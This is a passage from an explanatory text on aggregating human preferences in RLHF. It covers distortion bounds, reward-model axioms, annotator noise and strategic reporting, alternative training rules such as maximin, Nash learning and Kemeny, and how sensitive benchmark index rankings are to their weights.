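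### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a concept from social choice theory called distortion. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the benefit they might have had. They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

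$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

For large $\beta$, this is about half of $\beta$. The proof uses populations like the one in the previous example, but with many answers, only one of which has passionate supporters. All answers tie, so a method can only guess and will almost certainly be wrong. The formula measures how much votes exaggerate weak preferences. With $\beta = 5$, a utility difference of 0.1 moves a person's vote 12 percentage points away from an even split, while a difference ten times as large moves it only 49 points.

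| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF with no limit on departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion is worse when people choose more consistently, because their votes then carry less information about how strong their preferences are. The last column applies when there is no limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point. In that case, RLHF's distortion is always higher than the value in the third column if there are at least three answers, and it is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion.

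Gölz and colleagues show that the usual limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with $\beta$. Here is a version of their example with $\beta = 5$:

| | Answer $a$ | Answer $b$ | Answer $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
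| Win rate against $c$ | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

If $c$ makes up 99% of the answers in the comparison data, the scores of $a$ and $b$ depend almost entirely on how they do against $c$, so $b$ scores higher than $a$. This does no harm if training can move the model to $c$, which scores highest. But suppose the starting model gives $a$ and $b$ about equally often and almost never gives $c$. If training has to keep the model close to its starting point, it can only shift answers between $a$ and $b$. It shifts them to $b$, and users get less than a sixth of the utility that $a$ would give them.

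The example depends on comparison data that look very different from the starting model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the data match those answers. If the developer picks the two answers in each pair jointly instead of independently, the distortion may have no upper bound.

These numbers are worst cases and don't predict what happens to an ordinary chatbot. Gölz and colleagues assume unlimited data and consider one request at a time. The lower bound for all methods assumes one comparison per user. With several comparisons per user, the bound still applies to RLHF and to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer.

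They also give all users the same $\beta$ and the same range of utilities, so how consistently users choose becomes the measure for comparing how strong their preferences are. But a careful user with mild preferences can choose as consistently as a careless user with strong ones, so even a method with no distortion could favour careful users.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has a higher Borda count, so a reward model that can give any answer any score meets the Pareto condition. Real reward models must score answers that nobody has compared, so they work from features, which are numbers that describe an answer. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study reward models that multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model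 of this kind can violate the Pareto condition.

Their proof uses three answers and a near-copy of each. We can illustrate it by calling the two features length and accuracy:

| Answer | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |
| Revised short | slightly below 0 | above 0, by half as much |

Suppose 60% of voters give length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3. They rank the long answer first and the short one last. The other 40% only want short answers and rank them in the opposite order. Everyone prefers the revised short answer to the original. The majority cares more about its accuracy than about the missing words, and the minority likes that it is shorter.

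Because 60% of voters prefer long to medium and 60% prefer medium to short, a Bradley–Terry model makes these two gaps in score equal. One extra unit of length separates long from medium, while one unit of length and one of accuracy separate medium from short, so the gaps can be equal only if accuracy has a weight of zero. The fitted weights are about 0.27 for length and 0 for accuracy, so the original short answer scores higher than the revised one that everyone prefers. The majority cares a lot about accuracy, but its votes don't measure how much.

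The unanimous votes don't correct this because the two short answers are nearly identical. Ranking them correctly would improve the fit only slightly on that pair and worsen it on the others. Ge and colleagues extend the result to many other formulas for fitting a reward model. The example also violates a majority condition, which requires a ranking to win if it matches the majority's choice on every pair and the features can express it.

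Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, and a model with more features could distinguish the two short answers in other ways. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, from October 2026, reports that its method violated both conditions less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on artificial and real preference data.

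Better features can't remove disagreement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same. The other remains when the model can tell the answers apart but no single set of scores fits the votes.

In one example, three responses form a Condorcet cycle in which each beats the next with two thirds of the votes. If the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, the model wrongly predicts a tie between them. Better features allow it to give all three different scores, but no set of scores can fit these votes. Each win requires a lead of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, over the next response, and the three leads add up to the first response scoring 2.08 more than itself.

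Dong and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers. As the features became more detailed, the first kind of error fell and the second rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. More detailed features can't worsen the best possible fit if they keep every distinction the coarser ones made, because the model can still give the same scores as before. A rise in the total must then come from limited data, imperfect fitting or restrictions on the scores. Detailed features do reveal disagreements that coarse ones hide, and a single score can't satisfy both sides.

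### When one reward model is good enough

Pooling works well if disagreement has no pattern. Suppose each person's utility for an answer is the population average plus a random deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by average utility if the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. For every pair of answers, the win rate of $a$ against $b$ is then the same increasing function of the difference between their average utilities, so an answer with a higher average utility always has a higher Borda count.

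This condition allows for real disagreement as well as careless mistakes, as long as no answer divides people more than another. It fails for the Pell Grant, because information about it matters enormously to some students and hardly at all to others, while most other advice divides them less. A weaker condition is that deviations are symmetrical, so that large gains are as common as equally large losses. Aouad and colleagues show that, for each pair of answers, most people then prefer the one with the higher average utility, but that standard reward models can still rank answers in the wrong order.

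A pooled model may be right most of the time even when users clearly differ. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B. With anonymous labels, the reward model agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases. With labels on which all three types agreed, the figure was 93.9%. DPO did much worse, with 67.4% and 71.7% respectively. A developer may reasonably accept the simpler reward model if the remaining errors are minor, but not if they mostly affect one group.

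### How much of the disagreement is noise

The most direct way to measure noise is to ask the same person twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If errors are independent and equally likely for every pair, 68% agreement means people choose the answer they usually prefer 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes would then disagree on 32% of pairs. The sample is small, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but noise on this scale could explain much of the disagreement between annotators.

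Other evidence suggests that much of the disagreement is real. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the HelpSteer2 dataset, in which three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. In 24% of pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Noise could produce some of these cases, but *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated ratings of the same answer often form separate, polarised clusters. Random errors around a shared opinion would usually produce a single cluster.

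Experts also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes their disagreement about AI answers on mental health to different professional frameworks. If two therapists disagree about how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress, averaging their ratings may favor an answer that neither would give.

Noise can also be biased, and then pooling more labels doesn't cancel it out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistent annotators tended to err in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Part of this shift could come from removing people with unusual but sincere views.

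Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Some annotators answer only because the task requires it, and others form an opinion on the spot that depends on the wording. The researchers accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The problem is greatest for questions about values, where sincere people also disagree most.

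Asking annotators the same question twice doesn't show whether they all understand it the same way. One may consistently read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, but their disagreement is partly about what the question means. Clearer instructions could resolve that part, but not a difference in values.

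## Training a model under a rule chosen openly

When annotators sincerely disagree, training on their pooled annotations combines their preferences by something close to a Borda count. A developer who would rather defend a different rule can choose that rule first, then pick the data and the loss function (the formula that training minimises) to match. X, Y and Z are still three styles of answer, and the groups are still weighted by person.

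### Averaging over known user types

A developer can find out what type of user each annotator is, for example with a questionnaire, and train a separate reward model for each type. Shirali and colleagues then aim for the highest average reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_u w_u\, r_u(y)\Big] - \lambda\, D(\pi,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each answer $y$, $r_u$ is the reward for type $u$, and $w_u$ is that type's weight. $D$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving. In practice, the developer can relabel the original comparisons so that the answer with the higher average reward is marked as preferred, then train on the new labels with DPO.

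Suppose 90% of users get a reward of 0.5 from one answer and 1 from another, while the other 10% get 0.5 from the first and −10 from the second, which they find offensive. The second answer wins 56% of the votes, but its average reward is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first, so relabelling reverses the result. If the reward models are accurate and the data plentiful, the method finds the model with the highest average reward. It needs an extra reward model for every type of user, each with enough labels from people of that type.

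### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model to raise the lowest reward that any group gets, rather than the average reward. The developer needs to know the groups or infer them from patterns in the votes. If the groups' rewards are correct and comparable, no other model would do better for its worst-off group, apart from the effect of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But the result can depend entirely on one small group's reward model, which may be the least accurate.

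Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues followed with EM-DPO, which infers the types while it trains and minimises a form of worst-case regret. A type's regret is what it loses by not getting its favourite answer. Shirali and colleagues object that this procedure is complicated and lacks guarantees, and that votes identify the types only under additional assumptions.

They also have an objection to maximin itself. People's choices between answers depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes no vote. Shirali and colleagues ask which rules give the same ranking of answers whatever these constants are. They prove that, if rewards can take any value within some range and the rule is reasonably well behaved, it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. (The cube of a weighted sum would also pass, but it ranks answers in the same order.)

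In their example about summaries, all the rewards were between 0 and 4, and maximin chose medium summaries. If we add 10 to all the rewards of types A and C, everyone still votes the same way. But type B is now the worst off whatever the length, so maximin chooses short summaries, type B's favourite. Adding 10 to types B and C instead makes it choose long ones, type A's favourite. The average rewards rank the lengths in the same order in all three cases.

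To defend maximin, one has to let the rule use information other than preference data. Someone could fix the constants with the earlier stipulation that having no assistant is equally bad for everyone. Votes can't confirm this stipulation, but averaging needs an ethical assumption too. The proposition takes the size of each type's rewards as given, and votes reveal this size only if all types choose equally consistently. The proposition also leaves the weights open. Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight people equally, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

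Another way to protect the worst-off is to use regret. Adding a constant to a type's rewards doesn't change its regret, because the rewards for the given answer and the favourite answer rise by the same amount. The proposition doesn't exclude regret, since the proposition covers only rules that judge an answer by that answer's own rewards. The comparison of complaints that favoured Y in the running example used regret. A model that used styles X, Y and Z in 38%, 34% and 28% of its answers would reduce the largest average loss from 22 points to 14.

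### Rules that need only votes

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, does without a score for each answer. The developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the solution is a maximal lottery. It wins at least half the votes on average against any rival, as long as the developer sets no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The method needs only anonymous comparisons. It has the lowest possible distortion, but it ignores how strongly people feel. If the votes form a cycle, two users may get different answers to the same request. Training is also harder, because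 the model has to improve against rivals instead of raising a fixed score. One approach is self-play, in which an answer's reward is the share of the model's other answers that it beats.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the scores and change the loss function. If an annotator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, their Soft Kemeny loss is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(r_a-r_b)/\tau}}.$$

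As $\tau$ shrinks, this loss approaches 0 if the reward model ranks the pair as the annotator did and 1 if it doesn't. Minimizing it therefore means finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, which is the Kemeny rule. Among the rankings the reward model can express, this one puts a majority winner first if there is one. But the loss becomes almost flat for pairs the model gets clearly right or badly wrong, so training may do little to correct its worst mistakes.

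An and colleagues have a weaker case for their second loss, Soft Copeland, which is meant to imitate Copeland's count of majority wins and losses. They prove that the loss gets the majority's choice right for one pair considered alone. They also prove a result about counting wins, but within the model's own ranking rather than among the voters' majorities. When made as sharp as possible, the loss counts contradicted votes, just like Soft Kemeny. With a strong enough penalty on large differences in score, it becomes a Borda count instead.

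An and colleagues tested the soft Kemeny and Bradley–Terry losses on artificial votes on five, seven or nine options, with one adjustable score per option. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the true Kemeny ranking. The researchers did not train a language model, and their proofs assume unlimited data.

The rules lead to different results in the running example:

| Rule | What the developer needs | Style favoured |
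|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Rewards by type, in comparable units | Y |
| Lowest group reward (maximin) | The same, and a common zero | Z |
| Smallest maximum regret, one style only | Rewards by type, in comparable units | Y |
| Ordinary pooled reward model | Anonymous votes | Y |
| Nash learning | Anonymous votes | X, or X with up to 20% Z |
| Kemeny or Copeland | Anonymous votes | X |

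### Repairing linear reward models

Changing the loss function may not help a linear reward model, whose scores are weighted sums of features. Ge and colleagues showed that such a model can contradict a unanimous preference, and they proposed a rule to prevent this. The rule fills a ranking from the top. For each place, it goes through the answers in order of their Copeland scores and takes the first one that still allows a linear reward model to match every unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both the Pareto condition and the majority condition, but it assumes that each annotator's ranking is linear in the same features.

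*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* drops that assumption by giving each answer its own correction:

$$r(c) = \theta \cdot x_c + \varepsilon_c.$$

The reward for answer $c$ is $\theta \cdot x_c + \varepsilon_c$, where $x_c$ is the answer's features, $\theta$ is the weights and $\varepsilon_c$ is a correction. Suppose the only feature is length, and three answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2. Without the correction, the reward is linear and can rank the answers from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest, but it can't put the middle one first. With a weight of 1 on length and a correction of 1.001 for the middle answer, the rewards become 0, 2.001 and 2. The method finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and every majority preference, except that it leaves out some majority preferences if they form a cycle.

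The corrections exist only for answers that annotators have compared, so a new answer is scored by the linear part alone. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part's mistakes. The researchers tested it on sets of 500 questions. For each question, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The linear part reversed 1.39% of the majority and unanimous preferences, compared with 17.51% for an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.44% and 2.24%. The researchers had fitted the models to these same preferences, so the improvement may be smaller on new statements.

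Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the Pareto condition can still fail when the reward model is more flexible, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and limited weights. They attribute this to disagreement among voters. When voters disagree about a pair, a large difference in score increases the training loss whichever answer it favours, which limits the total difference the model can assign across pairs. Most of that total goes to common comparisons and those between very different answers, so the model can fail to respect unanimous preferences between similar answers.

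Changing the data can help. If the comparisons cover all directions in the space of features evenly, and the two answers are always equally far apart, a linear reward model satisfies the Pareto condition whenever at least two voters differ. Real comparisons will never be perfectly even, but a developer could select or reweight them to come closer. The majority condition can still fail even with perfectly even comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this condition is always desirable, because it can require a completely different reward model when one side's share of the votes moves from just below half to just above.

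### Maximising welfare with limits on harm

A developer may want a high average without letting anyone pay too much for it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to calculate such a compromise if everyone's utility is linear in the features of an answer. Let $z$ be a choice between two answers, $\alpha_z$ the difference between their features, and $p_z$ the probability that the model gives the first one. If person $n$ puts weights $\theta_n$ on the features, the model's benefit to that person, compared with tossing a coin for each choice, is

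$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2})\big].$$

The vector $\psi$ is the model's impact. It doesn't depend on $n$, so this one list of numbers is enough to work out the effect on every person. The possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides, and each impact inside the set corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's relevant parameters. Limits on harm are linear too, so finding the best permitted impact is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently.

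Suppose half the choices are between a long answer and a short one, and half are between an answer with an example and one without. Ann gains 12 from length and 4 from an example. Ben loses 8 from length and gains 4 from an example. All the sensible models always include the example, but they differ in how often they give the long answer:

| Aim | Long answers | Ann's benefit | Ben's benefit | Total |
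|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Highest total with nobody harmed | 75% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Maximin | 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The limit on harm has the same effect as raising Ben's weight from 1 to 1.5, the weight at which the gains and losses from length cancel out. In general, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that only people whose limits constrain the model get extra weight. Maximin is the special case in which the developer sets everyone's minimum as high as possible. Maximin is well defined here because the coin toss provides a common zero, which votes lack. But someone has to defend treating it as an equal starting point for everyone.

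They also describe a softer limit based on public spirit, in which people accept a personal loss if the average benefit is large enough. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how large it must be. The average benefit here is 1.5 per person, so Ben's loss of 1 would be acceptable if $(1-\gamma)\times 1 \le \gamma \times 1.5$, which requires a $\gamma$ of at least 0.4.

The researchers applied the theory to four collections of human choices:

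- **Kidney allocation:** respondents each made about 400 choices between two patients, described by five features such as years of waiting.
- **Food distribution:** 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices about who should receive a donation.
- **Language model responses:** 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset each made at least 20 comparisons, which the researchers reduced to 15 features.
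- **Trolley problems:** participants in the online Moral Machine survey chose which of two groups to save, with 20 types of character.

They did not train new language models, but fitted weights for each participant and calculated how different rules would affect everyone if a model faced the same choices. For the language model responses, some annotators did worse under the highest-total rule and under ordinary RLHF than they would have with a coin toss. With limits on harm, nobody fell below the chosen minimum, but average welfare dropped as the minimum rose. Most of this drop came from a few annotators whose limits constrained the model.

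Mistakes about those few people could leave everyone else much worse off. The researchers split each annotator's comparisons into random halves and used each half to estimate how including each person affected each other person. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. The same method can instead set a minimum for a group's average, which is easier to estimate, but the model may then still harm some members of the group.

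Assuming linear utility seems less of a problem. Adding squared features improved predictions of people's choices on both of the study's measures only for kidneys. In all four cases, treating utilities as linear when they included squared features would have lost at most 4% of achievable welfare.

### Annotators who exaggerate

Limits on harm also reward people for exaggerating. If Ben doubled his reported dislike of long answers to 16, short answers would give the highest total, and some long ones would remain only because of Ann's protection from harm. The share of long answers would drop from 75% to 33%, and Ben's true benefit would rise from 0 to 1.67.

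Pooled RLHF has a similar weakness, even though annotators never report a number. An honest annotator with a mild preference will sometimes choose the answer they like less. If they instead always choose the one they prefer, they appear to have a strong preference and gain influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such exaggeration always benefits the annotator in their linear setting.

Exaggerating stops helping if everyone already votes for their preferred answer every time, because nobody can go further. Assuming that training covers the same choices as later use, the model has the same average effect as picking a random annotator for each choice and doing what that person prefers. If every annotator has a fixed chance of selection, this rule is a random dictatorship. Nobody gains by lying, because an annotator's report matters only when that annotator is selected. The result holds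 for a model that answers roughly in proportion to the votes. If the developer then trains it to give only the highest-scoring answers, the rule becomes the Borda count again, and annotators again have incentives to lie.

A developer doesn't need to keep a separate model for each annotator, because a single model can match or closely approach the same average effect. The price is that strong preferences count no more than weak ones. With Ann and Ben, a random dictatorship gives long answers half the time, for a total benefit of 2 instead of 3. The loss can be almost total in the worst case, when a few people care intensely and most others lean slightly the other way. It was smaller in all four collections:

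| Domain | Accuracy of fitted preferences on new choices | Average split between majority and minority | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 74.5% | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 79.5% | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 70 to 30 | 41.8% |

Losses were larger where people were more evenly divided. The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable. The fitted preferences gave high probabilities to wrong answers so often that always guessing 50% would have done better on the study's main measure of prediction, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably noise.

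Median rules also limit the effect of exaggeration. Suppose three annotators give length weights of −1, 2 and 3. If the third reports 30 instead, the mean rises from 1.3 to 10.3, but the median is still 2. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues use this idea in Median-of-MLEs, which is approximately proof against lying even when votes are noisy. A developer can also settle each choice separately by majority vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, lying never helps a voter under this rule, or under any rule in which an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it. Like random dictatorships, these rules ignore the strength of preferences.

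Research on auctions suggests another approach, which is to add a penalty to the loss function for the most that anyone could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that this can make a system look safer than it is, because training has to search for the most profitable lie and may miss it.

### Serving people separately

The developer may not need a compromise. A personalised system learns what each user prefers, from earlier choices or from what the user says, and aims for the highest reward for that user. In the running example, giving each group its favourite produced a much higher average than any shared option. Personalisation requires several choices from every user or a reliable way to identify a new user's type. It also requires training and storing more models. If the system can't recognise the user's type, it has to fall back on a shared rule. Shirali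 and colleagues add that a shared model may be better when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

Offering a few models is cheaper, but users have to find the right one. Alternatively, the developer can train a set of reward models so that the share scoring one answer above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the running example, ten reward models would be enough: five would rank the styles as programmers do, four as students do and one as group C does. Together they would reproduce all three vote shares exactly, including the tie between X and Z, which no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can do. The developer would still have to decide which reward model to use for each answer.

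That decision is easy if the answer affects only the person who asked, but much harder when allocating kidneys or donated food, or resolving trolley problems, because the outcome affects several people who may want different things. If two patients prefer conflicting rules for allocating a kidney, the system can't follow both. Randomly selecting a reward model for each case would represent opinion fairly over time, but two patients with identical needs could be treated differently because the system happened to select different models.

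Everyday requests can have the same problem. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant for a letter to frighten a tenant into leaving, and the landlord gains 3 points while the tenant loses 8. A perfectly personalised assistant writes the letter, because the tenant's loss is not part of the landlord's reward. A limit on harm could prevent this, but only if the developer has data on what tenants want, and the landlord's past requests won't provide it. The developer could still personalise the length and layout of the landlord's letters while applying a shared rule to threats.

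## Building and checking a benchmark index or a leaderboard

People choosing a model rarely know how its developer weighted different annotators. They are more likely to look at a benchmark index or a leaderboard, whose makers also choose weights. These weights are easier to check because index makers often publish them with the scores on each test.

### The weights in one current index

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis now weights its four categories at 25% each. The company used the same weights at the start of 2026, changed them in June and again in September, and returned to them in October.

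The company has also moved tests between categories. In version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June, it classed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, as scientific reasoning. It now classes the test's successor, HLE-Diamond, as general knowledge. The next table therefore sorts the tests by the kind of work they involve. SciCode, a test of programming for scientific research, counts as science here, although the company classed it as coding.

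| Kind of work | Version 4.1 (June 2026) | Version 5.0.1 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Office and professional tasks | 34%: GDPval-AA 20, τ³-Bench Banking 14 | 20%: AA-Briefcase 15, AutomationBench-AA 5 |
| Reading long documents | 6%: AA-LCR | 5%: GDP.pdf |
| Programming and computer administration | 16%: Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 25%: FrontierCode 15, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10 |
| Science | 20%: SciCode 8, GPQA 6, CritPt 6 | 25%: Terminal-Bench-Science 15, CritPt v2 10 |
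| Knowledge and hard exam questions | 24%: Humanity's Last Exam 12, AA-Omniscience 12 | 25%: AA-Omniscience 15, HLE-Diamond 10 |

Weight in the index shifted toward the tasks of programmers and scientists and away from other professional work. Tests of work in code or at a command line, including the scientific ones, rose from 24% to 40% of the index. GDPval-AA, which covers 44 occupations, went from having the largest weight to having none. The 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase all come from four business scenarios.

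In the running example, these changes favour group A. None of the nine current tests measures how well a model teaches a student. Health is one of the 42 topics in AA-Omniscience, but the company's two dedicated health tests are outside the index. The company's separate multilingual index covers 16 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba.

Most of the changes had little to do with who uses AI. Artificial Analysis removes a test when the leading models' scores on it become too similar to tell them apart. For CritPt, a physics test, it dropped 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. This doesn't change the order of those seven models on the test, but it makes the gaps between their scores 1.75 times as large (70/40). The test therefore affects their overall order more than its unchanged 10% weight suggests.

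Removing a whole test can matter more. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the index and GPT-5.5 scored 55. Their Elo ratings on GDPval-AA were 1638 and 1531. If the company converted these ratings to points as it now does for AA-Briefcase, the difference added (107/2,000) × 20 = 1.07 points to Claude Opus 4.8's lead on the index. Without GDPval-AA, the two models would then have been about level.

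### How easily the leader changes

The effect of changing the weights depends on how much one model's lead over another differs between tests. Let $d_i$ be that lead on test $i$. Moving a share $\delta$ of the total weight from test $j$ to test $i$ changes the overall lead by $\delta(d_i - d_j)$. In the running example with weights by person, moving 1.5% of the total weight from students to programmers cancels Y's lead of 0.7 points over X, because 0.015 × (28 + 20) = 0.72.

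Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, on which the company Hugging Face averaged six tests for 4,576 models. They first estimated how many different things the tests measure, by breaking the differences between models down into independent patterns. If pattern $i$ explains a share $\lambda_i$ of the variation, the effective number of measures is

$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

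Six equally important patterns give a value of 6, and a single pattern gives 1. On this leaderboard, the largest pattern explained 75.6% of the variation. If the other five shared the rest equally, the formula would give 1/(0.756² + 5 × 0.049²), or about 1.7, matching the value Sha and Zhao report. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

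With so much agreement, the leader might seem secure. But Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights and found that the leader often changed. In their main version, every possible set of weights was equally likely, and 23 different models came first at least once. They also tried weights that stayed closer to one sixth per test, and weights that varied more:

| Standard deviation of each test's weight | Share of trials in which the leader changed |
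|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 7 percentage points | 19% |
| 14 percentage points (main version) | 38% |
| 29 percentage points | 63% |

The tests agree mainly on which models are strong and which are weak, and this agreement is little help in ranking the best few. The strongest models also differ in more ways, with an effective number of measures of 2.52, compared with 1.40 among upper-middle models. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics test, so giving mathematics moderately more weight could easily put another model first.

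Sha and Zhao say a value of 1 means that all tasks rank the models in the same way, but the value is also 1 when two tests rank the models in exactly opposite ways, because one pattern still explains all the variation. In that case, the weights alone determine which model leads. An evaluator therefore needs to check whether the correlations between tests are positive or negative.

A single score also can't track two tests well when they are negatively correlated. If two standardised test scores have a correlation of $\rho$, their average has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with each of them, and Sha and Zhao prove that no other positive weights give a higher correlation with both. Among 188 mostly well-known models, MATH and a reasoning test called MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, so even the best combined score has a correlation of only 0.42 with each test. Across all 4,576 models,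 the correlation between the two tests was about +0.5. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size. A buyer comparing models of similar size may therefore face a trade-off that isn't visible in the full leaderboard.

Dropping one of two similar tests can still change which model ranks first. BBH and MMLU-Pro ranked models in almost the same order, and together they had a third of the total weight. Dropping MMLU-Pro left about 97% of all pairs of models in the same order, but the leader fell to fourth place. An evaluator could reduce the two tests' combined weight because they are near-copies, unless they represent different groups of users. In that case, an evaluator who drops one group's test should give its weight to the other.

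### Why some rankings hardly change

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, report a ranking that is much less sensitive to weights. Seven models each ran a simulated online clothes shop. Growth in the shop's assets made up 70% of the score, reliable shipping and refunds 20%, and continuity 10%. Continuity means that the model kept running the shop until the end. The researchers then recalculated the results with two other sets of weights:

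| Model | Business | Reliability | Score at 70/20/10 | Score at 50/40/10 | Business only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.614 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 | 0.573 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 | 0.440 |
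| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.398 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 | 0.226 |

Changing the weights can only swap Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model got full marks for continuity, so its 10% weight has no effect on the order. In 20 of the 21 pairs among the seven models, one model is better at both business and reliability, so it ranks higher under any positive weights on those two components. In the remaining pair, Gemini is better at business and GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol moves ahead if reliability gets more than about 31% of the total weight, with the extra weight taken from business.

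The ranking is less secure if the weights of the eleven scenarios change. DeepSeek and Claude Opus each led in four scenarios, Claude Fable in two and Qwen in one. Opus did best when a supplier failed, when demand collapsed, when a trade war disrupted supplies, and when several problems arrived together. It averaged 0.69 in these four scenarios, compared with 0.63 for DeepSeek. The four scenarios now make up 36% of the score, and Opus would win overall if they made up more than 58%. The owner of a shop with unreliable suppliers could reasonably use such weights.

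StoreBench's ranking is stable because its components put the models in nearly the same order, although its scenarios rank them differently. It also compares only seven models, whereas the Open LLM Leaderboard had thousands, many of them so close to the top that a small change in weights could put any of them first.

### A procedure for checking an index

An evaluator who has the score on each test can run five checks. The table applies them to the running example with weights by person, where Y wins.

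| Check | What the evaluator does | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure leads | Look for pairs in which one model does at least as well on every test | None, so different weights could reverse any pair |
| Redundancy | Calculate the correlation between every two tests | −0.79, −0.50 and −0.14: the tests conflict |
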